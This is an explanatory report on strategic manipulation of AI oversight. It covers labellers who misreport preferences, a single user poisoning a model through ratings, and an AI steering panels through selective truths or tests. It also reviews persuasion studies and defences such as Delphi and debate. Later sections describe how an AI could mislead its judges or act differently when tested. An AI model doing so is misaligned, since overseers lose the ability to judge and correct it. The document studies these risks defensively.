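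In an invented example, nine labellers judge answers by how many safety warnings and how many headings they contain. Eight give warnings a weight of 1. The ninth dislikes warnings and gives them a weight of −1. Nobody cares about headings, so everyone's true weight for them is 0. The model can write an answer with one warning and no headings, or an answer with one heading and no warnings.

| Ninth labeller's report | Total for the answer with a warning | Total for the answer with a heading |
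|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 − 1 = 7 | 0 |
| Claims a weight of 10 for headings | 7 | 10 |

After the lie, the developer trains the model to leave out the warning, and the true total value falls from 7 to 0. The ninth labeller reported her view of warnings honestly, so a check of that feature alone would find nothing wrong.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example with three features to prove that one strategic labeller can reduce the true value of the model's behaviour from nearly the maximum to nearly zero, however many labellers there are. Collecting more data does not help, because the developer then estimates the false weights more accurately too. But the example is extreme, because the honest labellers' preferences are so weak that together they count for no more than the strongest preference one person can report. The lie also depends on the model being unable to write a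 warning and a heading in the same answer. If it could write both, a false claim about headings would only add headings.

### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any training method under which no labeller can gain by lying performs badly in some cases. They treat the choice between possible answers as an election. If labellers may hold any preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to randomised methods show that the only methods that remove the incentive to lie are those that follow one labeller, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random between such rules.

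Suppose each of nine labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeller. All nine have the same second choice, worth almost 1 to each, and every other answer is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of almost 9. But a method that follows one labeller, even one chosen at random, will pick somebody's favourite, which has a total value of only about 1. Rules that choose between two fixed answers do no better, because with enough possible answers there is always a case in which the two almost never include the shared second choice.

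With k labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total value, which is 11% with nine labellers and 0.1% with 1,000. This is a worst-case bound, and such a method may do much better when people disagree in more ordinary ways.

### Using the median instead

The median escaped the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on a single risk scale because the voters had single-peaked preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a similar escape by assuming that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others, within fixed limits. Each labeller then simply wants as much as possible of the features they like and as little as possible of those they dislike. Their method, called the pessimistic median, has four steps:

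1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Work out a margin of error for each estimate.
3. For each feature, find the median of the labellers' weights, and repeat this for every set of weights within the margins of error.
4. Choose the behaviour whose worst score across all those medians is highest.

In the headings example, the reported weights are eight zeros and a 10. The median is 0, so the lie has no effect.

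If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With limited data, an estimate can have the wrong sign, and a labeller may then gain a little by misreporting. The limit on that gain halves when she makes four times as many comparisons. But her comparisons must cover everything the model might do, not only its best behaviour, because a lie could push the model in any direction.

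The method also needs a lot of data to find good behaviour. Adding labellers shrinks one part of the error but increases another part in proportion to their number. That second part shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so keeping it constant while doubling the number of labellers would take four times as many comparisons from each of them.

The guarantee of good behaviour also relies on the median labeller's views being close to the mean, which is not always true. If 80% of labellers give information about the Pell Grant a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 10, the mean is 1.2 but the median is −1, however many people take part. The researchers did not test the method in experiments, and a real language model's features are much harder to identify and vary independently.

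Developers could also pay people to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that can encourage honest opinions even when nobody can immediately check the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Why pooled ratings may be harder to exploit

Ordinary preference tuning pools everyone's comparisons instead of estimating each person's weights, which limits how far one person can exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that values are weighted sums of features. They prove that, if the training prompts resemble the prompts people use later, the tuned model benefits each person as much on average as a lottery would. For each prompt, the lottery picks one of the labellers who rated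 it and follows that person's choice.

If nine labellers have equal shares, each controls a ninth of this lottery. If one labeller would honestly choose an answer 73% of the time but instead chooses it every time, the chance that the lottery picks that answer rises by 3 percentage points, a ninth of the 27-point exaggeration. If all the labellers already choose their preferred answer every time, nobody can exaggerate, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the process becomes strategyproof.

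This result and the finding that labellers gain by misreporting under the Borda count seem to conflict because the two papers assume different kinds of training. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer, so a slight change in the scores can replace one answer with another. The same change has only a slight effect on the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues consider, which varies its answers in line with the scores. Real training usually falls between the two. The harder a developer pushes a model towards the highest score, the more one false rating can matter when two answers have similar scores.

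As the 1/k bound implies, the lottery can do very badly when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. To see how often this happens, the researchers analysed real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. A strategyproof lottery lost only a limited part of the best possible value in all four datasets. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

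One person can also control more than a ninth of the lottery. Labellers rate different prompts, so the only person to rate prompts on an obscure subject controls the whole lottery for that subject.

### An experiment with one ordinary user

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary chatbot user could change what a model tells other people. Their simulated user could only write prompts and vote the model's own replies up or down. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset and retrained the model. In the main experiments, the simulated user supplied 10% of the 2,000 training items.

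The main results are for Zephyr-7B, and the researchers cross-checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. Both are small models, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) each. The table shows how often the retrained model gave the response the user wanted.

| User's aim | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | The model kept its original answers |
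| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | The model kept its original answers |
| Insecure computer code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice figures look more alarming than they should because the model had only two options, so random guessing would have scored 50%. When answering in its own words, the model did not state the false facts even if the strategic user had supplied 40% of 5,000 items. In a preliminary test where the user supplied half of 10,000 items, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to encourage, probably because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often.

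These results come from a method that learns from separate up-votes and down-votes. With DPO, the researchers report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These figures suggest that DPO was much less vulnerable, although the researchers describe the two methods' results as comparable.

Adding ordinary ratings gave little protection. When the researchers mixed 100 of the strategic user's ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do not cancel them out.

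The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

These results come from simulated retraining, without the filters and checks a company might use. The experiments do not show that one person has changed a commercial model in this way, or that a hundred ratings would matter among millions. The researchers say they could not evaluate companies' private safeguards, and that they contacted major developers about the weakness.

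### What companies do with users' ratings

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of how a company trains on users' behaviour. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Several of the steps would make it harder for one user to have much influence:

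- Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, then discards prompts that closely resemble others.
- No single character can supply more than 3% of the conversations.
- The main reward comes from trained annotators. Users' reactions play only a supporting role, because Meta found them noisy even after extensive filtering.
- Each new model goes through automatic tests, a review by people who try to make it misbehave, and a seven-day trial that typically gives it to 10% of users.

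Meta experimented with five kinds of user reaction but used only two to select training examples: a thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation. A strategic user's thumbs-up could therefore affect training, but only after several other steps.

Meta designed these steps mainly to improve quality, and they do not all protect against strategic participants. Its list of main sampling limits includes a cap per character but none per user. Relying on trained annotators also gives more influence to a smaller group, any of whom could act strategically.

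Having several people judge each pair of answers can limit one annotator's influence. In a test with three annotators per pair, Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair was about as accurate as one trained only on unanimous judgments. A company with honest annotators therefore has little reason to pay for extra reviews, even though those reviews would make a dishonest annotator easier to spot. The researchers caution that tasks with factual answers may need more agreement.

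Meta's checks revealed one failure. The reward model trained on users' conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 71% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations did so only 44% of the time. In the trial with real users, engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two models' rates, or a rate above 65%, as a warning. That should help to catch a broad change in behaviour, but a false claim about one obscure subject would hardly affect either measure.

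OpenAI has also confirmed that users' votes can affect its models. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward and made the model too eager to please. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

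The votes in this episode came from a great many people, and no strategic participant caused it. But it shows a company's checks can miss a change that affects ordinary conversations, so they might well miss a narrower one. OpenAI has since promised to give more weight to testers' judgments and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour. Neither company's account explains how much one user's votes can count or whether anyone looks for coordinated voting.

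### When the model changes between ratings

In the theory and experiments above, the developer collects all the ratings before training starts. Some companies now retrain much more often. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes a system that uses people's interactions with the current version of its Composer model to produce a new version every five hours. Cursor also reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its model that suggests code as a programmer types, and collect the data for the next training step.

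Developers have a good commercial reason to work this way. When Meta trained a model on prompts from conversations with its latest version instead of older versions, engagement among active users rose by 10.6%.

Frequent retraining makes labelling a form of live judgment. A strategic participant who rates a fixed batch has to guess what effect her ratings will have. With live feedback, she can try the new version of the model, see whether it has changed and adjust her next ratings. Her early ratings can also affect which answers other people see and rate, much as early votes on Reddit affect which comments people read.

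Honest users can correct the model faster too, if they notice the problem. They would probably reject code that doesn't run, but might accept code that works but has a hidden security flaw. The developer has less time to check each version. A seven-day trial like Meta's cannot fit between versions released five hours apart, so the developer has to rely on faster tests or check some versions only after release.

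Live feedback can also change what honest labellers think of the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which showing labellers a single video of an AI agent's behaviour significantly changed their preferences. The paper suggests regularly showing labellers what the current version does so that their expectations are accurate. But if a strategic participant has already changed that version, the demonstrations could spread her influence to honest labellers. Whoever chooses the demonstrations would also have some of a facilitator's power, because choosing unusually good or bad examples could shift the ratings without anyone lying.

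## What can the AI being judged do to its judges?

An AI supplies the answers that people rate, and their ratings can change it. It may also know more than its overseers about how it would behave. Economists have studied how far an interested party in this position can influence someone else's decision. Their models assume that this party wants a particular result, which may or may not be true of a given AI.

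### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk is communication that takes no effort or sacrifice from the speaker and that the listener cannot check, such as an AI's assurance that it would never help with a cyberattack. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a rational listener can learn from a better-informed speaker with different interests. In its model, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

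Suppose a panel sets restrictions on an AI from 0 to 10 and wants the number to match the AI's risk. Before the AI reports its risk, every level is equally likely. The AI knows its risk and wants restrictions one point looser than the panel does. If the panel believed exact reports, the AI would report a risk one point too low. If the panel expected this and added the point back, the AI would understate its risk by two points. The panel therefore cannot trust any exact report.

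The panel can trust a vaguer report. If the AI says only whether its risk is above or below 7, the panel does best to set restrictions at the middle of that range, 8.5 or 3.5. An AI whose risk is exactly 7 wants restrictions of 6, which is halfway between the two. An AI with a lower risk prefers 3.5 and one with a higher risk prefers 8.5, so neither has a reason to lie.

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, derives the ranges for any gap between what the speaker and the listener want. In this example, k ranges are possible only if 2k(k − 1) × gap is less than 10.

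| Gap between what the AI and the panel want | Most ranges the AI can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 7 |
| 0.5 points | 3 |
| 1 point | 2 |
| 2.5 points or more | 1, so the panel learns nothing |

The AI's assurances have even less influence on a yes-or-no decision about release. If the AI wants approval however risky it is, a safe model and a dangerous one will give the same assurances, so a rational panel will ignore them.

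Such an AI can still be credible on other questions. Suppose the panel will approve the model for at most one of two uses, and the AI doesn't care which. It can truthfully say which use is safer, because either answer serves it equally well. In Wolitzky's version, a seller who truthfully names the better of two products raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Wolitzky questions whether this honesty is robust, since a speaker with even a slight preference between the products might name the one it prefers instead.

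A speaker has reason to exaggerate when listeners take its statements at face value. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) combines cheap talk with DeGroot's model of repeated averaging. In the combined model, a speaker exaggerates more when each listener gives it less weight. By the paper's formula, an AI with a tenth of the weight in each overseer's view would want to overstate its position tenfold. Rational listeners would allow for this, and when exaggeration is strong they can learn only which side the speaker is on.

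All these results require the panel to know what the speaker wants, and an AI's aims are often part of what the panel is trying to find out. Suppose a panel thinks a model is 30% likely to be safe and will approve it at 50%. The panel also thinks there is a 60% chance that the model reports its safety honestly and a 40% chance that it always says it is safe. Out of 100 such models, 30 are safe and say so, and 28 of the 70 unsafe ones also say they are safe. A model that says it is safe therefore has a 30 in 58 chance of being safe, or 52%, so the panel approves it.

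An unsafe AI always gets approval by lying and never would by being honest, so steering is as large as possible. In this example, the panel stops believing the AI's assurance only when its trust in the AI's honesty falls below 57%.

### Choosing the test

A panel that distrusts an AI's assurances can ask for a test, but much then depends on who designs it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender who chooses the test and must publish the result can gain a great deal without lying. Its example is a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant, but the same numbers apply to the panel that starts at 30% and approves at 50%.

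If the sender runs no test, the panel rejects the model. A perfect test would get the model approved 30% of the time. The sender does best with a test that passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones.

| Out of 100 models | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the models that pass are safe, which is just enough for the panel to approve them. The panel therefore approves 60% of the time, although it knows that only 30% of models are safe and that the sender designed the test to win approval. Rejecting the models that pass would not help, because they are as likely to be safe as unsafe. The panel makes the right decision for 70 models out of 100, the same number as if it had rejected all of them without a test.

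The sender's gain depends on how sure the panel must be before it approves. If the panel starts with a 30% belief, the highest possible chance of approval is 30% divided by that threshold.

| Confidence the panel requires | Approved | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 75% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 33% | 5% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% |

A stricter panel gets a better test because the sender needs a more convincing result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating, including selective disclosure and cheap talk, can raise the sender's 60% ceiling when the panel is rational and has these beliefs.

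### Persuading a majority

A sender facing a vote needs to convince only enough people to win. Suppose nine overseers each start out 30% confident that a model is safe but require different levels of confidence to approve it, from 50% for the most lenient to 90% for the strictest, in steps of 5 points. Under majority rule, the sender has to satisfy the fifth most lenient overseer, who requires 70%. The sender's best test then wins approval for 43 models in 100, of which 13 are unsafe. If approval had to be unanimous, the sender's best test would win approval for only 33, of which 3 are unsafe.

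*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) proves that in cases like this every voter, including the most lenient, does at least as well under a stricter voting rule. The proof assumes that the voters rank the possible states of the world in the same order and would all agree if they knew the truth. Voters benefit because the stricter rule forces the sender to run a better test.

The sender can exploit conflicts between voters' interests. In a version of Alonso and Câmara's example, three overseers each represent a different group of users. Releasing the model would help one group and harm the other two, but none of the overseers knows which. An overseer gains 1.1 points if the release helps her group and loses 1 if it harms it. Without more information, each expects to lose 0.3 points from a release, so all three vote against it. If they learn which group would benefit, the two overseers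 whose groups would be harmed still vote against it.

The sender instead runs a test that identifies only one of the losing groups. Each of the other two overseers then has an even chance of gaining 1.1 points or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so both vote for release. The model always wins the vote, and each overseer loses 0.3 points on average, even though nobody told her anything false.

An AI that knew which group would benefit could do this with words alone. Any truthful statement that rules out one losing group as the beneficiary wins the vote, so the AI has no reason to lie. *Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg) shows that an expert's cheap talk can leave every voter worse off on average, under many different voting rules.

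Alonso and Câmara find that under simple majority rule, at least half of the voters can never gain from the sender's influence, compared with voting on their original beliefs. The voters could promise to reject anything short of a perfect test, but a majority would be tempted to break that promise after seeing a fairly good one. A voting rule is easier to enforce than such a promise, but requiring unanimity may block good proposals and lets one strategic overseer veto a release.

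### Which model fits an AI?

Bayesian persuasion usually describes the developer better than the AI. A developer may decide which tests to run and how hard to make them, and it can commit to that design by registering it in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that medical researchers do this. The AI controls only its answers, but if it can recognise a test, it may be able to behave differently during it, which would make the published result less informative than the overseers believe.

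*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers a similar weakness, in which the sender can sometimes replace an official report with a message it chooses, and the reader cannot tell when it has done so. Overseers would be in the reader's position if a model could sometimes tamper with its own evaluation.

Much of what an AI produces can be checked only in part. Overseers can run its code, for instance, but they cannot check a promise about how it will behave next year. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable evidence and cheap talk, meaning claims that can be false without penalty, as the two ends of a range. Where an AI falls on that range depends on the overseers' time and skill as well as on the AI, because a claim that nobody has time to check is close to cheap talk.

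### What persuasion experiments have found

Real overseers may discount the claims of a speaker with a stake in the outcome less than they should according to the theory. The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from private conversations about politics, money and health.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. In three of its four experiments, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat on another subject.

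| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies and researched them in advance. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

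The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Akbulut and colleagues, whose own study appears below, report that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) similarly found that factual detail mattered more than personalisation or model size.

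Those factual claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a bad sign for overseers who have to read a long safety argument written by the model they are judging.

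When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a panel's vote to release a model would stand even if its members later changed their minds.

Telling people about the speaker's interest may not help much either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. When the chatbot only listed these products first, 26.8% of participants chose one. The figure was 55.5% when it actively promoted them, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and participants had been warned that the chatbot would promote some items. The label and warning had reduced the figure only slightly. This gives little support to the idea that people automatically discount what an AI says when it has an interest in their choice, though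 shoppers may have found the chatbot's arguments useful.

### An AI with a hidden goal

An AI trying to influence a panel would probably not reveal its aim. Google DeepMind tested hidden aims with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, learned more about it, and gave their opinion again. They could then sign a petition, seek advice or stake part of their payment on their choice.

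The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three sources of information:

- an AI with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques
- an AI with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation
- a set of one-sided information cards, with no AI

The model, Gemini 3 Pro, was most effective in finance and least effective in health. On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more opinions than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition. On health, the AI that was not told to manipulate people was less likely than the cards to strengthen their existing views. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

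In the policy conversations, the researchers used another model to check the AI's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The AI that was told to use them was not significantly more persuasive on policy, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's answers would therefore be a poor way to measure its influence on overseers.

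People in that study had come to discuss the subject on which the AI was trying to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when the AI has to wait for a chance to raise the subject. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it fitted naturally into a conversation.

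After eight weeks, the hidden campaign had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have shifted it by about 1 point, a difference that could have been chance. Four in ten of the people using the persuasive version never came across the subject.

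An overseer who questions an AI about its own safety gives it the opening that Velez and colleagues' chatbot usually lacked. A smaller test in the same study is closer to that situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. An overseer would have more reason to be suspicious than these participants, but would also have more to read and less chance of checking it all.

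### Models trained to win approval

In the persuasion experiments, a person told the AI what to argue for. Training can produce a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a model can answer only half of its questions correctly. Labellers approve 90% of its correct answers, 10% of its plainly wrong ones and 40% of wrong ones that look convincing. If all its mistakes are plain, labellers approve half of its answers. Even if the model cannot learn to answer more questions correctly, training that rewards approval can still teach it to make its mistakes look convincing. If all of them do, approval rises to 65%, although the model is still right only half the time.

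In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After ordinary RLHF, the model was better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programming problems. People with more time to check might have caught more of the mistakes.

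Those models are now old, and the later experiments relate to the finding only indirectly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In that study's data, false claims were linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot. A labeller who rewards answers for seeming informative could therefore reward false ones too.

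Approval may also favour persuasion that is hard to notice. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from conversations in their hidden campaign and generated replies using the instructions for open persuasion. A reward model scored the subtle replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones.

The flattering GPT-4o update, which users' votes had helped to shape, is an example of a deployed model influencing users in ways its developer had not intended. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

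Nothing in this evidence shows that Wen and colleagues' models or GPT-4o were trying to obtain a particular verdict, so it doesn't establish that they were strategic participants. The title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that an AI may not even need to plan to be persuasive. Accepting a wrong answer does an overseer the same harm whether or not the model was strategic, but the cause affects what a developer should fix. A model that training has made eager to please should behave that way whatever is at stake, while a model that is steering its judges should become more persuasive, or less honest, when their verdict affects its own release. Researchers could test for this by giving similar panels the same questions and changing only what the model believes the verdict will decide.

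### One speaker and nine judges

No study has tested whether an AI can influence a live panel that is judging it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but did not test this. Akbulut and colleagues say that their one-to-one conversations only partly address the manipulation of groups. In the studies of AI members and facilitators in live groups, the AI's own future did not depend on the groups' decisions.

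A panel could be more vulnerable than a single judge. Majority voting works well when overseers make different mistakes, but an AI that gives all of them the same misleading account can lead them to make the same one. On the panel of nine whose members were each wrong 30% of the time, one strategic overseer raised the error rate of a sealed majority vote from 9.9% to 19.4%. An AI with no vote would raise that rate from 9.9% to 26.7% if it increased every overseer's chance of error by 10 points, to 40%.

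Discussion among overseers might reduce the damage, since one who spots a false claim can warn the others, but it might also spread the damage. Overseers have reason to discount what the AI says in its own favour, but less reason to discount the same argument from a colleague who believes it and has nothing to gain.

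## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An organiser could prevent much of the steering in live judgment by forbidding overseers to communicate, but then nobody could warn the others about a false claim. Most defences allow some communication and remove whatever gives a strategic participant the most influence. Medians and similar rules limit the effect of a false ballot, while the defences below change what happens before the ballots are counted.

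### Private votes before and after the exchange

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) points out that groups often follow their most dogmatic or dominant members instead of the most knowledgeable, and that some members play political games for their own gain. The Delphi method, which dates from work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, tries to share knowledge without these effects. Panellists answer a questionnaire privately. A facilitator sends them a summary without names, and the panellists privately answer again. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers. Panellists can't time their votes to exploit a running total, and they don't know which answer came from the most senior person.

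Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that had tested Delphi's accuracy. Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. Against a simple average of estimates from people who never interacted, it won 12, lost two and tied two. These results suggest that secrecy does little harm to accuracy, but they don't measure resistance to a dishonest member. *BARD* (2020) cautions that the gains came from short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, and that Delphi had not been tested on complex reasoning. Judging whether a model is safe to release involves a lot of complex reasoning.

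The content of the summary matters. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's average and others only the reasons behind the answers. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. Showing only reasons should also make stubbornness less useful, because a stubborn overseer with no argument would have to invent a convincing one, whereas an average pulls everyone towards her without it.

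A Delphi facilitator has a great deal of power because panellists can't see the answers behind the summary. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes and gave them a false group answer. Most moved towards it, the effect grew over the rounds, and their confidence mostly rose. An easy remedy is to circulate every answer without names. Each panellist can then check that her own is there and recalculate the median.

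Some newer designs put a live discussion between the two private votes. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss the anonymous answers and then answer alone again. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used this protocol, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, to keep peer pressure from distorting the scores. It isn't clear that live discussion adds much to a written exchange. Rowe and Wright cite six studies that compared Delphi, which uses written exchange, with a similar design that included discussion. Two favoured discussion, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi.

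The main drawback of the Delphi method is the time it takes. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests it as one way for experts to grade AI companies' safety policies, but warns that it is slow and hard to coordinate. Panellists also tend to drop out after each round, while a strategic participant has a strong incentive to stay. If three of nine overseers leave and she remains, her share of the vote rises from 11% to 17%.

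### Who gets a seat

A panel open to volunteers will attract people who want a particular result. Random selection makes it much harder for them to get in, provided that most of those invited accept. Suppose 1% of a population would act strategically. If everyone accepted, a random panel of nine would have a 9% chance of including at least one strategic participant. But if every strategic person accepted and only 5% of the others did, strategic people would make up 17% of those who accepted, and the chance would rise to 81%. Raising the others' acceptance rate to 50% would lower the chance to 16%.

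Paying people and making it easy to attend is therefore a security measure as well as a matter of fairness. Gelauff and colleagues suggest stipends that participants could spend on childcare or a faster internet connection. Meeting online saves travel but excludes some people who are uncomfortable with the technology, and attendance can be less reliable because people have committed less. Random selection from the whole population also gives up expertise. A panel that has to interpret technical tests could draw its members at random from a list of qualified reviewers, but whoever compiles the list would have some influence over the result.

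Proof of identity stops one operator from occupying several seats with false accounts. It doesn't stop a real person from lying or taking a bribe, and it can discourage honest people from taking part. Gelauff and colleagues cite a review of online discussion which concluded that identifying participants makes debate more rational and civil but may reduce participation. An employee who knows about a model's faults might stay away if her employer could learn her name. The organiser can check identities and hide them from the other overseers, as Delphi does. But the list of names could still leak, and the other overseers can't point out a conflict of interest that the organiser has missed.

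Organisers can also require AI participants to disclose that they are AI. This would help because people in live text chats were hardly better than chance at identifying AI members. But a strategic operator would ignore the rule unless identity checks enforced it, and even a verified person could paste in AI-written arguments. Disclosure alone is also weak protection, since the students whose trivia assistant turned against them knew from the start that it was an AI.

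### Limiting how many people one speaker can reach

A stubborn member gains influence by talking more than the others, and a speaking queue with time limits can remove that advantage. Stanford's platform uses such a queue and hosted more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish trial, the platform's automated discussions shifted opinions about as much as moderated ones, and a later trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this. An organiser can therefore probably limit speaking time without losing the usual effect on opinions, although neither trial tested a dishonest speaker. Equal time also restricts an overseer who has found a serious fault and needs longer to explain it, so she should be able to circulate her evidence in writing.

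Splitting the panel into separate rooms limits how many people a speaker can reach. Suppose nine overseers, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, meet in three rooms of three. The organiser can count nine individual votes, or let each room's majority cast one vote. The table shows how often the panel reaches the wrong decision if one member always votes for the wrong answer and discussion has no other effect.

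| Situation | Nine individual votes | One vote per room |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| The strategic participant persuades nobody | 19.4% | 21.9% |
| The strategic participant persuades both people in her room | 58.0% | 38.5% |

If all nine panel members shared a room and a strategic participant persuaded everyone, the panel would always be wrong. Splitting the panel into separate rooms reduces that risk under either method of counting votes. Giving each room one vote reduces it further but loses about 2 points of accuracy when everyone is honest. That loss is worth accepting only if a strategic participant would win over a whole room on more than about one panel in ten.

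Splitting people into separate groups does not have to waste what they know. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that combining the answers of a few small discussion groups was more accurate than averaging a large crowd. The discussion mattered, since people who answered a second time without it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

### Putting an advocate on each side

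An AI that argues for its own release gives every overseer the same one-sided account. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's false claims.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one of the answers and the judge could ask it questions. The study collected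 507 human judgments.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debate, one judge decides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
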